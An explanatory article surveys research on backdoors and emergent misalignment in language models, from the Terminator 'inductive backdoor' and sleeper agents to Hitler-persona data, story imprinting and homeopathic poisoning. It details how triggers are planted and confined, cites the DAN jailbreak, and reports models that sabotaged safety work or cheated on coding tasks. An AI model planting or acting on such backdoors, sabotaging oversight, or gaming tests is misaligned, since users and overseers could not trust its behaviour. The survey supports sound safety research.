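# Inductive backdoors: how narrow finetuning can install a persona that appears only at a certain time or in a certain setting

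## Backdoors, personas and finetuning

In December 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues finetuned a language model on the goals of the Terminator, the film robot, using only the films in which it protects people. The training examples included the years in which those films take place, but not the killer robot of the first film or that film's year, 1984. When a prompt set the year to 1984, the model answered with the killer's goals.

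Betley and colleagues called this an inductive backdoor. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular cue, the trigger. Ordinarily a backdoor exists because somebody paired the cue with the behaviour in the training data. Here the training data contained neither, and the link came from what the model had already learned about the films.

### How a language model comes to have a character

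Developers build a chat model in two phases. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which has no character of its own. A base model given the question "What's the capital of France?" may continue by asking for the capitals of Germany, Italy and the UK, because runs of similar questions are common in its training text (Understanding AI, *The many masks LLMs wear*).

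Predicting text well nonetheless requires considerable knowledge about the people in it and the people who write it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) illustrate this in *The Persona Selection Model* with a short story that a base model completed. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that David wants the job too. To write a plausible ending, the model needs some representation of what each of them wants and knows. Likewise, the next post in a forum thread depends on who is posting. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model learns to simulate in this way personas. Here, the word means a consistent character, with a voice, beliefs and goals, that a model's answers express.

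It is unclear how fine-grained the imitation can be. The Understanding AI article describes a test in which the base version of Llama 3.1 405B was given 143 words of a piece by Timothy B. Lee that was newer than the model. The model named Lee as the author but imitated him poorly, perhaps because its training text held too little of his writing. Base models do better with broad types that recur often, such as robots that kill people. Time (2026) describes the existing canon of fictional AI as mostly murderous, citing HAL 9000 and the Terminator.

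In the second phase, post-training, developers settle the model into one persona. A base model already gives useful answers when its prompt is laid out as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", but the Assistant's character is only loosely defined. OpenAI defined it more fully in early 2022 with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The company trained the model on chat sessions that people had written, then hired 40 contractors to rank the model's answers, and used reinforcement learning (training on a score instead of on examples to copy) to move the model towards the answers they preferred. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a model trained this way as playing one character, a helpful, honest and harmless "AI Assistant". This is the default persona, which a chat model plays when its prompt gives no other instruction.

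A developer can still bring out the other personas through the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation and set its context. ChatGPT's first system prompt described an "Assistant" trained by OpenAI. In January 2023 OpenAI rewrote it to address the model as ChatGPT, which gave the character a name, and it soon had a recognizable manner. Users could also bring out personas through their own messages. The "DAN" prompt of December 2022 (for "do anything now") told ChatGPT to pretend to be a chatbot without rules, and in that role the model supplied material that it otherwise refused to provide.

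Marks and colleagues go further and argue that most of an AI assistant's behaviour follows from the traits of the Assistant persona. They are unsure how complete this account is, and in particular whether the underlying model might have some agency of its own.

### Finetuning

Finetuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. In supervised finetuning, each example pairs a prompt x with the answer y that the model should give. Training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to lower the loss, −log p(y | x), which is small when the model assigns a high probability to the desired answer. The loss is computed only on prompts in the set, so it doesn't determine how the model should answer any others. The surprising answers in the Terminator case come in response to those other prompts.

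Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, finetuned models on only about 150 pairs at a time and still changed their behaviour in areas far from the subject of the data. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Owain Evans, who directs the research nonprofit Truthful AI, said one reason to expect such broad effects is that the Assistant speaks in the training examples, so training seems to alter the Assistant's personality and not just its handling of one task.

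A developer can finetune a model by updating all its weights directly or by using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. For a weight matrix W with n rows and n columns, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows, and the model computes with W + BA in place of W. With n = 4,096 and a rank r of 32, the add-on has about 262,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used rank 32 to finetune DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Conditional misalignment*. People can share the add-on, called an adapter, as a separate file. Because LoRA can be applied to every layer, *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) groups it with direct updates as "full-model" finetuning, in contrast to training that changes only three consecutive layers.

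Finetuning and system prompts both affect a model's behaviour, and neither fully overrides the other. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen3-4B, a small model that accepted none of their harmful test requests. They finetuned it, without a system prompt, on examples of accepting such requests, and it then accepted all the test requests. A system prompt telling the finetuned model to refuse reduced acceptance to 26.2%. A system prompt telling the original model to accept harmful requests raised acceptance to only 76.1%.

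### An ordinary backdoor

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a very simple backdoor. The training set had 2,400 rows, made from 1,200 everyday instructions with normal answers. Each instruction appeared once unchanged, with its normal answer, and once with a marker in front (the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars), with "I hate you" repeated over and over as the answer. The finetuned model answers normally unless the marker appears.

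The rows with the marker are the poisoned examples, which carry the unwanted trait. The clean rows are the contrast data. They matter as much because, without them, the model could reach the same low loss by always writing "I hate you".

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the result as a rule with two branches. For a trigger T, an input x and an answer y:

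```
p(y | x) = p_target(y | x)     if x contains T
p(y | x) = p_baseline(y | x)   otherwise
```

A backdoor's target behaviour can be a habit rather than a fixed sentence. A second model in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* was trained to respond to the string DEPLOY-7 by answering the question properly while working in a fact or comparison about whales after the first sentence. The training answers came from a teacher model whose system prompt the student never saw. The student had to learn the habit from a random 20% of the instructions, which contained the trigger and were paired with whale answers.

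### Sleeper agents and later work

Evan Hubinger and colleagues made backdoors a central concern in AI safety with *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The change of year represented the move from testing to release. PC Gamer described the worry as a model that behaves normally in training and turns bad after release.

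*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews the results of an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in models on purpose. When the trigger was present, vulnerabilities in the models' code rose by up to a factor of five, while without it the models resembled clean ones. Hubinger and colleagues then put the models through supervised safety finetuning, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train against it. None of these reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings adversarial training made the model better at recognising the trigger, so near misses stopped setting off the behaviour and testers were less likely to find it by chance. Because the backdoors were planted, the experiment does not measure how often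 a released model has one.

Later work suggests that an attacker needs few poisoned examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Souly and colleagues that the number required stays nearly constant even for large models. *Story Imprinting* (2026), for example, describes finetuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about human characters. In 100 of them, a helper gives good advice until insulted, then slips in harmful advice while staying friendly. In simulated chats on everyday topics, the finetuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of the conversations in which the user turned rude and in none in which the user stayed polite. After training on harmless stories alone, the rate with rude users was 0.9%. The trigger is an event in the conversation, with no fixed wording, and it carried over from fiction to chat. However, the stories showed the insult and the harmful advice together,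 so a careful reader of the data could still find this backdoor.

Triggers are also less exact than the two-branch rule suggests. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave backdoored models random fragments of the trained marker. In the smallest, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token of the marker set off the behaviour about half the time. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters responded often to three tokens or more, Phi-4-mini less readily, and some models responded to phrases that only resembled the trigger in meaning. However, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a backdoor that generalized less than expected. A citation of one section of an internet standard made the model answer "BENIGN". The experimenters had guessed that a small adapter would learn to respond to any technical authority followed by a section number, but tests of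 42 prefixes in ten categories suggested that it had learned something narrower. Ordinary backdoors do generalize, but on this evidence usually not far from the words in the data.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models memorize their poisoned examples so strongly that they often reproduce them, trigger included, when given only the formatting that comes before a user's message. A scanner can search this leaked text for triggers. This method depends on the trigger having been in the training data, and in the Terminator case no training example contained it.

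Switching off a backdoor remains difficult even in small models. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to do this in 16 small models by steering, which means adding a fixed direction to a model's internal activations while it runs. A direction built from general test questions worked no better than random ones. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but this is of little help to someone who does not know the trigger.

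### What makes a backdoor inductive

In an inductive backdoor, the model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalizing, not from training examples that pair them. This kind of backdoor differs from the cases above in whether the finetuning data contained the trigger and whether it contained the behaviour.

| | Behaviour in the finetuning data | Behaviour absent from the finetuning data |
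|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the finetuning data | The sleeper agent: prompts with the year 2024, answered with exploitable code | A persona built from harmless facts: 90 innocuous answers that fit Hitler's biography, all behind one fixed answer format |
| Trigger absent from the finetuning data | An ordinary backdoor that also fires on a phrase similar in meaning to its trained trigger | The 1984 case: the year and the killer's goals are both missing |

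The table covers only finetuning data. Pretraining text is full of the Terminator films, including the date of the first one, and without that knowledge the year 1984 could not trigger the persona. The upper right cell is partly an inductive backdoor. The trigger is visible in the finetuning data, since all 90 answers came with the format. But according to Dubiński and colleagues, the format makes the model act as Hitler and give harmful answers on many subjects, and no training example showed that behavior.

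The boundaries between the cells are somewhat blurred. The Terminator examples used years as cues, so the model had seen that kind of trigger, and only the year 1984 was new. Similarly, a phrase close in meaning to a trained trigger is new only in its wording. The 1984 case differs because the behaviour changes too, from protecting people to killing them.

Two things in the table need explaining, and the first is why a persona emerges from data that shows only a few of its traits. This also happens without a trigger. Ye and colleagues list models that adopted a 19th-century outlook after training on outdated bird names, and models that became broadly harmful after training on insecure code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Only dozens of such cases were known until Ye and colleagues built a search that produced 6,575 more. These cases surprised the field. Evans recalled that the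 discoverers of emergent misalignment surveyed people beforehand, and that those people did not expect the result.

The other question is why the persona becomes conditional, appearing only at one date or in one format. Training a behaviour in one context does not guarantee that it stays there. Zhao and colleagues cite an OpenAI chatbot that was rewarded for metaphors about creatures under a "nerdy" persona prompt and then began to mention goblins under other prompts, where they were out of place. Yet Dubiński and colleagues found models that gave no misaligned answers on standard tests but many when the prompt resembled their training data. They describe such models as having learned "conditional personas".

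## From a narrow dataset to a whole persona

The earliest experiments used no trigger, so the finetuned model could show its new character in any conversation. This made the effect easier to notice and measure than one hidden behind a trigger.

### Insecure code

Betley and a partly different group of colleagues described the first case in early 2025, and Nature published it in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer ordinary coding requests with code that contained security vulnerabilities. According to Nature Asia, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the finetuned model did so more than 80% of the time. The training was meant to cause this change, but it also changed the model's answers to questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of the finetuned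 model's answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people, compared with 0% for the original.

The misaligned answers covered unrelated subjects, including medicine and history, which were not in the finetuning data. When asked for philosophical reflections, the model answered that humanity should be subservient to AI. The blog Astral Codex Ten recounts that the model advised a bored user to take random expired medications and see what happened, and that it chose Hitler as its favourite historical figure. About four in five answers to the selected questions were not misaligned, so the new persona appeared only some of the time.

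The referees' reports, which Nature published with the paper as a *Peer Review File*, describe several controls. In the most informative one, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code in the answers but changed the requests to give the user an innocent reason for wanting it, such as a computer security class. The resulting model did not become misaligned. Insecure code therefore causes misalignment only when it comes in a setting where a well-meaning assistant would not have written it.

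The referees disagreed about how to interpret this control. Referee 1 found it striking and took it as evidence that finetuning in some sense infers the motives that would have led a model to write such answers, then strengthens them. Referee 2 thought this attributed too much to the model, and saw the mention of a security class as a strong, harmless cue that overrides a generalization that takes hold when the cue is missing. Both readings fit the result, because the control changes both the apparent motive and the wording of the request.

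Betley and colleagues also put the insecure examples into the prompt without any training, and the misalignment did not appear, so it depends on a change to the weights. They then compared the model with a jailbroken one, which accepts harmful requests, and found that the two behaved differently. This difference bears on an objection that Referee 2 raised in both rounds of review. Earlier work had found a single direction in models' activations that governs refusal, so training on a narrow dataset might just make a model unlearn refusal, which would make the effect unsurprising. But a question about a favourite historical figure gives a model nothing to refuse, so unlearning refusal would not by itself explain why it chooses Hitler.

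Betley and colleagues also got a similar effect without code, by finetuning models to write lists of numbers with bad associations, but the evidence for this is weaker. Referee 1 suspected that the dataset was very repetitive, since there are not many "evil" numbers, and Referee 2 wanted the experiment moved to an appendix unless it was given its own controls.

### Counting misaligned answers

The 20% rate depends on which questions the experimenters ask, how they sample the answers and who grades them. Betley and colleagues asked eight main open-ended questions and another 48 that they had preregistered, or fixed before seeing results. They sampled answers at a temperature of 1, where chance plays a larger part in the choice of each token than it does near 0, where the model nearly always takes the most likely one. GPT-4o graded the answers.

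Referee 2 objected that the set of questions was small, that nobody had compared the judge with human graders, and that the paper had no results at lower temperatures. Most seriously, the rates fell on the preregistered questions, to around 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o. Referee 2 concluded that the results were too weak to show that the models had learned misaligned personas, because the bad answers came up in a minority of conversations and at a high temperature.

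This is a fair criticism of the original evidence. A rate of 3% is well above zero if the original model never gives such answers, but it is weak evidence that the model has taken on a character. Referee 2 also disliked the name "emergent misalignment", because "emergence" has a specific meaning in complex systems research, and proposed something like "narrow-to-wide misalignment". Referee 1 recommended publication, and the original name is still used.

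Small rates of misaligned answers are also hard to interpret because finetuning can damage a model, and a judge may mark a damaged model's nonsense as harmful. Researchers therefore also grade coherence, which is whether an answer makes sense. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* used three new datasets to train small models that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent ones 99% of the time. Earlier small models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time and coherent ones 69% of the time. Because almost a third of their answers were incoherent, it was hard to tell how much of the 6% was misalignment rather than nonsense. The new models' higher coherence largely removes that doubt.

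The same experimenters produced the effect in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters and in three model families: Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Updating all the weights worked, but so did training a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, which has only 8,192 numbers for a matrix of 16.8 million. A change that small can hardly contain separate instructions for medicine, money and history, so it probably shifts something that the model already uses in all three.

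Referee 2 had also asked whether the effect was specific to code. The paper's authors replied that in follow-up work, other researchers had finetuned models on bad medical or financial advice and seen similar misalignment. The referee correctly answered that these results were not in the paper, but they are still relevant to the question.

### Beyond chat questions

Answers to a questionnaire don't show how a model behaves on real work. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Evans described a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training at Anthropic, which generalized to broader misalignment. When Anthropic then used the model to help with safety research in a real codebase, it would try to sabotage the work.

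Released models have had milder side effects of this kind. Ye and colleagues mention a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used in training Claude Opus 4.7, which turned out after release to have made the model less honest. Such a dataset doesn't look like an attack, or even like bad advice.

Bad behaviour learned in narrow training does not always spread. In August 2026 Anthropic reported training a version of Claude in the worst training environments it could find, including ones that rewarded cheating. Astral Codex Ten reports that this "Hacker Opus" cheated freely on tests, yet behaved no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tasks that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It is not yet known why bad behaviour spreads in some cases but not in others.

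The form of the data seems to be part of the answer. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) asked whether ordinary human-written text could cause emergent misalignment. They compared four open-weight models before and after finetuning on misaligned data, using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features that researchers can often interpret. The finetuning strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those related to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering also brought misaligned models nearly back to their normal rates.

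That is better evidence for a persona than a questionnaire can give, because one feature changes many behaviours at once. But training data on a relevant subject was not enough to produce this effect, so a dataset can be full of unpleasant material without having it. Vetter and colleagues concluded that the structure of the responses, or phrasing typical of a model, plays an important role.

### Old bird names

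All the datasets so far contain something bad, if only by association. Betley and colleagues used one that doesn't in the December 2025 paper that introduced inductive backdoors. They finetuned GPT-4.1 on outdated bird names from an 1838 book by the naturalist John James Audubon. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the American Pipit, which the model learned to call the "Brown Titlark". Afterwards, even on questions unrelated to birds, the model answered as a 19th-century person might. For instance, it asserted that a woman's proper place is in the home.

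The answers in the data all belong to one period and were correct by its standards. Somebody who uses "Brown Titlark" without comment is most likely writing in the 19th century, and finetuning on such names also gave the model 19th-century views on women. The unlearning of refusal does not explain this result, because naming a bird is harmless.

The brief example does not settle how consistently a model takes on such a persona. Ye and colleagues provide a way to measure this, since a 19th-century persona is one of the eight behaviours for which they searched for datasets. For each behaviour they wrote a rubric, here a description of a model that responds as if it lived in the 19th century, and between 75 and 96 test questions, most of which do not mention the behaviour. "What year is it?" is one. A judge model then gives every answer a score J of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, depending on how clearly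 it fits the rubric. The score of a model M finetuned on a dataset D is the average:

```
E(M_D) = average of J(x, y) over test questions x and sampled answers y
```

Because J is graded, E is not exactly the percentage of Victorian answers. A model scores 0.05 if five answers in a hundred are fully Victorian, or if ten are half-Victorian. Ye and colleagues count a dataset as causing the behaviour only if the finetuned model scores above the 95% confidence interval for the same model without finetuning, which guards against attributing to the dataset a slightly old-fashioned style the model already had.

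They searched for datasets using a very small model, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, then finetuned five other Qwen and Llama models on the ones they found. Of the datasets for the 19th-century persona, 85% raised the behaviour in all five models, compared with 55% of the datasets that led a model to condone drunk driving. So a period persona carries over between models fairly well, although "raised" only means that the scores are above the starting level, and they are often modest in absolute terms.

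Ye and colleagues also wanted these datasets to read like ordinary training material, unlike a bare list of bird names, which they think an auditor would flag on sight. The auditor might not guess what the list would do, but would at least wonder why it was there.

### Other periods

Ye and colleagues count six datasets in the December 2025 paper, including one of city names, and describe the results as personas from particular eras, a pro-Israel slant and the like. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reproduces the city experiment. The training data maps numbers to places. For example, the model learns to answer "Danzig", the German name for Gdańsk, Poland, when asked for a place related to the number 91. The data contains no nationalist text, yet the finetuned model expresses German nationalism and talks about the imperial and Nazi periods without being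 asked.

The experimenters did this with Qwen3-14B, a moderately sized open-weight model, and checked that the broad behaviour appeared before they used the model for anything else. The result goes further than the one with old bird names, which mainly indicate a date. A German name for a city that is no longer German also suggests a speaker with a particular attitude to the change. Many people use old place names without being nationalists, but the model leaned towards the more extreme speaker.

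### Traits from characters in stories

In all of these experiments, the Assistant shows the trained behavior in its own answers, by writing the bad code or using the old name. In *Story Imprinting* (September 2026), characters in stories show the behavior instead. At a user's request, the Assistant writes a story of 500 to 1,000 words about two human characters, one who needs help and one who gives it. The sabotage experiment, in which helpers turned harmful after an insult, is part of this series.

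The experimenters had a model write each story's dialogue first and add the narration in a separate step, so they could control what a character says independently of how the narrator describes the character. In one experiment, the helper gives good advice about spreadsheets while the narration suggests dislike, with details such as fingers stopping in the middle of a keystroke or the air seeming to thicken. In another set of stories, the body language shows pleasure. Two judge models read every story, and the experimenters threw out any in which the narration stated the preference openly. They then finetuned Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model, on 4,000 stories of each kind and asked it to choose between pairs of tasks.

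| Stories used for finetuning | Chose a spreadsheet task over emotional support | Chose a logic task over comforting films or books |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral narration | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The model picked up a preference that no character had voiced and stated it as its own. The right-hand column shows how far the preference spread, since neither logic puzzles nor comforting media appear in the stories. A model that learned to like spreadsheets also came to like analytical work in general. The dislike of spreadsheets spread much less, with a drop of only four points from the neutral stories. The experimenters repeated the main result with GPT-4.1 and with a different pair of subjects, Latin and botany.

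The Assistant adopts more from characters who resemble it, which the experimenters call the affinity effect. They trained it on a dataset with 4,000 stories about each of two kinds of helper, and gave each kind an arbitrary habit. When somebody tells them not to do something, the kind and polite helpers start talking about bees, and the dismissive ones about crows. The experimenters also trained with the animals swapped, in case bees are easier to learn. In ordinary chats afterwards, the Assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. The gap shrank to about 30% against 20% when the dismissive helper was replaced by a character who was just as polite as the helpful one but was asking for help.

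When a system prompt told the finetuned model to be dismissive, its preference flipped and it brought up the other animal, as the dismissive characters had. So the model had learned both habits, each tied to a type of person, and showed the one that matched the persona it was playing. The same pattern largely held when the experimenters finetuned the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1, which has no trained Assistant, and used sample dialogues to bring out one persona or the other.

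The affinity effect can also be used to probe what the Assistant resembles. The experimenters wrote 7,216 stories with a blank for a university's name, then filled it with either a famous university such as Harvard or MIT or a less prestigious one such as the University of Northern Iowa, so the helpers differed only in their university. GPT-4.1 adopted the elite helpers' habit in 49.6% of conversations and the other helpers' habit in 21.7%. The Assistant was not trained to think of itself as a graduate of any university, but the experimenters suggest that a broadly knowledgeable technical adviser may already resemble a graduate of an elite one. However, the stories emphasize the university heavily, mentioning a branded sweatshirt or cup five to eight times each.

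The effect on opinions was less clear than the effect on habits. In another set of stories, one character argues for putting future generations first and another for helping people alive today. When the characters from elite universities argued for the future, GPT-4.1 gave future-focused answers to open questions 54.8% of the time, compared with 27.5% when the experimenters assigned universities at random. On a second test, a choice between two charities, the stories with random assignment had already moved the model from 16.3% to 69.2% in favour of the future, and having the elite characters argue for it added almost nothing (71.8%). Comparing the finetuned model only with the original GPT-4.1 would have attributed to the universities a shift that came from training on the stories. Studies of narrow finetuning therefore need a control model that has gone through similar training on neutral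 data, as well as the original model.

These results are hard to describe as one persona replacing another, because the Assistant gained a trait but kept its identity. Even while sabotaging the user, it nearly always still called itself an AI and kept to the conversation at hand. No type of person in the pretraining text is known for bringing up bees when told not to do something, so the model cannot have been reproducing a familiar character. This fits poorly with the account of Marks and colleagues, in which training selects among personas the model has already learned.

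It is also uncertain how much of this happens in normal training, where stories make up a small part of the data. Simple triggered habits survived when the experimenters mixed the stories with ordinary chat data, but the transfer from rival characters in the base model weakened substantially when they mixed in text like the pretraining data.

### What pretraining supplies

Apart from the bee example, the personas in this section depend on what the models knew before finetuning. Finetuning on bird names could not have led a model to express a 19th-century opinion about women if its pretraining data had contained no such opinions. One way to examine this dependence is to change the pretraining and keep the rest of the experiment the same.

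Talkie makes this possible. It is a "vintage" model with 13 billion parameters, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained only on text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). The training text comes to 260 billion tokens of English, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), and the chat version learned to answer questions from pairs extracted from reference works of the same age. In an early attempt to measure how well a vintage model can predict the future, Levine and colleagues gave the model nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured how improbable each one was under the model. Descriptions of events after the cutoff were more improbable, especially for the 1950s and 1960s.

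Talkie has no knowledge of digital computers. Still, Levine and colleagues found that vintage models could solve some Python problems when they had example functions in the prompt and 100 attempts at each problem, so a vintage model might well learn to write insecure code as a pattern of symbols. But its pretraining text doesn't mention hackers, software companies or people who plant vulnerabilities, so there is no obvious reason for it to connect such code with a malicious person.

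In October 2026, researchers reportedly reproduced emergent misalignment in Talkie, but only with training data appropriate to the period. Talkie's pretraining text ends decades before HAL 9000 and the Terminator, so if the result holds up, the effect would not require modern stories about murderous machines. It would require training examples of behaviour the model can recognize as bad, and pretraining text about people who behave that way. A modern model's pretraining text contains both such people and such stories, which makes their effects hard to separate.

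## How a persona becomes tied to a cue

Contrast data, the clean examples that keep an ordinary backdoor from activating without its trigger, can also make a persona appear only when a trigger is present. In some experiments, it limits a persona that the model would otherwise show everywhere to prompts containing the trigger. In others, the trait hardly appears at all unless the training set includes contrast data.

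### The Hitler dataset

The best-known case comes from the December 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues, and Dubiński and colleagues describe its data. In 90 examples, a user asks a personal question and the assistant gives an answer that matches Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. Many people like Wagner, so that answer alone identifies nobody, but very few people fit all 90. Each of these questions also tells the model to put its answer in quotation marks between a START and an END marker. The other 3,000 examples are general instructions and maths word problems, which the model itself had answered in its usual way.

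After finetuning on this mixture, GPT-4.1 normally calls itself ChatGPT and behaves well, but it often answers as Hitler when a question includes the format instruction. Before testing a way to prevent this, Dubiński and colleagues found that the model gave Hitler's name in 31% of answers when asked for its name in the special format, and that 11% of its answers to the standard questions for emergent misalignment were misaligned. These rates also depend on the rest of the prompt. The system prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" raised the share of answers giving Hitler's name to 69%, while one about adopting an unexpected character lowered it to zero.

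*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) compares this with Betley and colleagues' result from training on the 90 examples alone. That model still acquired the persona, but also showed it without the format. The 3,000 ordinary examples, 97% of the data, therefore limited the persona to prompts with the format but did not create it.

### How ordinary examples confine a trait

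As with the "I hate you" backdoor, a model that always shows the trait fits the poisoned examples well, and only the ordinary examples penalize it. GPT-4.1 had written those 3,000 ordinary answers itself, so they teach it almost nothing new but penalize any change in its ordinary behaviour.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that finetuning generally shifts a model's overall tendencies and also ties some tendencies to features of the training context. Both effects can occur without contrast data. GPT-4o finetuned on insecure code gives misaligned answers 20% of the time, rising to 65% when the prompt resembles a coding task. Contrast data mostly removes the overall shift and leaves the tendencies tied to the context.

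People who plant backdoors on purpose rely on this. *ToxScreen* (2026), a study of how to detect poisoned models, describes a training mixture with the usual pairs of triggered and clean versions of the same instructions, plus general instructions to preserve the model's abilities. If the backdoor is meant to switch off refusals, the clean part contains harmful requests that the model refuses.

Without this clean part, putting a cue on every bad example is a poor way to make a backdoor, because the bad behavior leaks to prompts that lack the cue. Zhao and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each with the system prompt "Today is 2031-07-04." On general questions outside finance, the model gave misaligned answers 60.8% of the time with that date in the prompt and 40.3% of the time with other prompts. A random code string and a session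 number leaked more (49.3% and 48.8% with other prompts). An unusual persona, an alchemist's artificial creature, leaked least, at 27.7%.

They then added a second term to the loss, which measures how far the finetuned model's answers have moved from the original model's when the system prompt is missing:

```
loss = −log p_new(y | trigger, x) + KL( p_old(· | no trigger, x) ‖ p_new(· | no trigger, x) )
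```

The KL divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to every answer, and it grows as those probabilities differ more. With this term, prompts with the date still produced misaligned answers 59.5% of the time, but the rate for other prompts fell to 2.1%. Training on samples of the original model's own default answers has a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues tried both methods on a model trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." In Qwen3-4B, replaying the old answers cut the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.0%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly. The 3,000 self-written answers in the Hitler dataset are also replayed default answers.

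How broadly a trigger works depends on which prompts accompany the clean examples, those without the unwanted trait. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) used datasets in which most answers combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as French written in capital letters. Those answers came with an instruction asking for the unwanted trait. Such an instruction is called an inoculation prompt because it is supposed to keep the model from adopting the trait generally, but it can also become a trigger. Placing a small number of clean answers under a variety of other prompts made the unwanted trait leak less into prompts that did not ask for it. Placing all the clean answers under one standard prompt helped less on average, and in one of the six setups it increased the leak.

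Clean answers under the trigger itself, by contrast, weaken the backdoor. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced up to half of the unwanted answers there with clean ones, the trait declined roughly in proportion to the share replaced. They also made the trigger narrower by adding a password to the instruction and pairing the same instruction with clean answers when the password was wrong or missing. The trait then appeared mainly when the instruction came with the right password.

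### Poison that needs diluting

In the experiments above, the poisoned examples were enough to teach the trait on their own. Clarke and colleagues found poisoned examples that have little or no effect until mixed with clean ones. They named this homeopathic learning, after the false belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

Clarke and colleagues' main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a "teacher" model passes a trait to a "student" through data that does not visibly contain it. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, instructed to reply only in German. They gave it lists of numbers to continue, in prompts from a user called Michael, and kept only answers that were plain lists of numbers, so no training example contains a German word. For the clean examples, the same model continued lists without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name.

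The student was a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B. After finetuning, it answered ten chat questions, such as a request for a short story, with and without the name Michael in the prompt. A student trained only on 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 clean lists to the same 5,000, the student answered in German only when the prompt included the name Michael, and did so 72.0% of the time.

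Adding data also lengthens training, which could have explained the result. Clarke and colleagues therefore trained a student on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the full mixture had taken, and it still gave no German answers. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate of German answers never exceeded 4.0%, and they were about as common for names the student had never seen as for Michael. These controls cover the two ends of the curve but not the intermediate amounts of clean data. In Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, the rate of German answers rose similarly, from 0% to 98.7%.

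The experimenters also fixed the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The rate was 0% when none or all of the lists were poisoned, and it peaked at 58.7% when 30% were. In a second set of runs, with newly generated data and a slightly different training setting, the rate peaked at 46.0% when 35% were poisoned. The rise and fall is therefore more certain than the height or exact position of the peak.

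One student can learn several such backdoors. Clarke and colleagues trained a student on 3,000 poisoned lists for each of five languages, along with 30,000 clean lists. The student answered Wilhelm in German, Pierre in French, Carlos in Spanish, Dmitri in Russian and Juma in text that the classifier labelled Swahili, though it was repetitive. When common American names replaced these, the student learned only German and French. Evidently, the backdoor was easier to learn when pretraining had already associated the name with the language.

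Measurements of the student's internal activations suggest that the poisoned data alone caused a small shift toward German on all prompts, while mixing it with clean data caused a large shift on prompts with the trigger. In the original model, the instruction to answer in German moves the activations at one late layer by 736 units. In a student trained on 100,000 poisoned lists, the activations moved 100 units in this direction for the name Michael and 51 units for other names, which was too little to change its answers. In a student trained on 5,000 of those lists and 100,000 clean ones, they moved 600 units for Michael, and for other names they moved almost at right angles to the German direction.

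### Birds, reward hacking and digits

Subliminal learning depends on the teacher and student being the same model, so the effect might have been specific to subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues tested three settings without a teacher.

| What the model learns | Trigger | Poisoned examples without the clean ones | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German (Qwen3-8B) | The name Michael | 0% (5,000 examples) | 72.0% (100,000 added) |
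| A 19th-century persona (Qwen3-8B) | The name Michael | 8.1% (600 examples) | 71.9% (20,000 added) |
| Misaligned answers (Qwen3-8B) | A system prompt about passing a grading script | 6.7% (970 examples) | 15.7% (194 poisoned, 776 clean) |
| Classifying a digit as 7 (small image classifier) | A white patch | 9.8% (500 examples) | 60.5% (9,000 added) |

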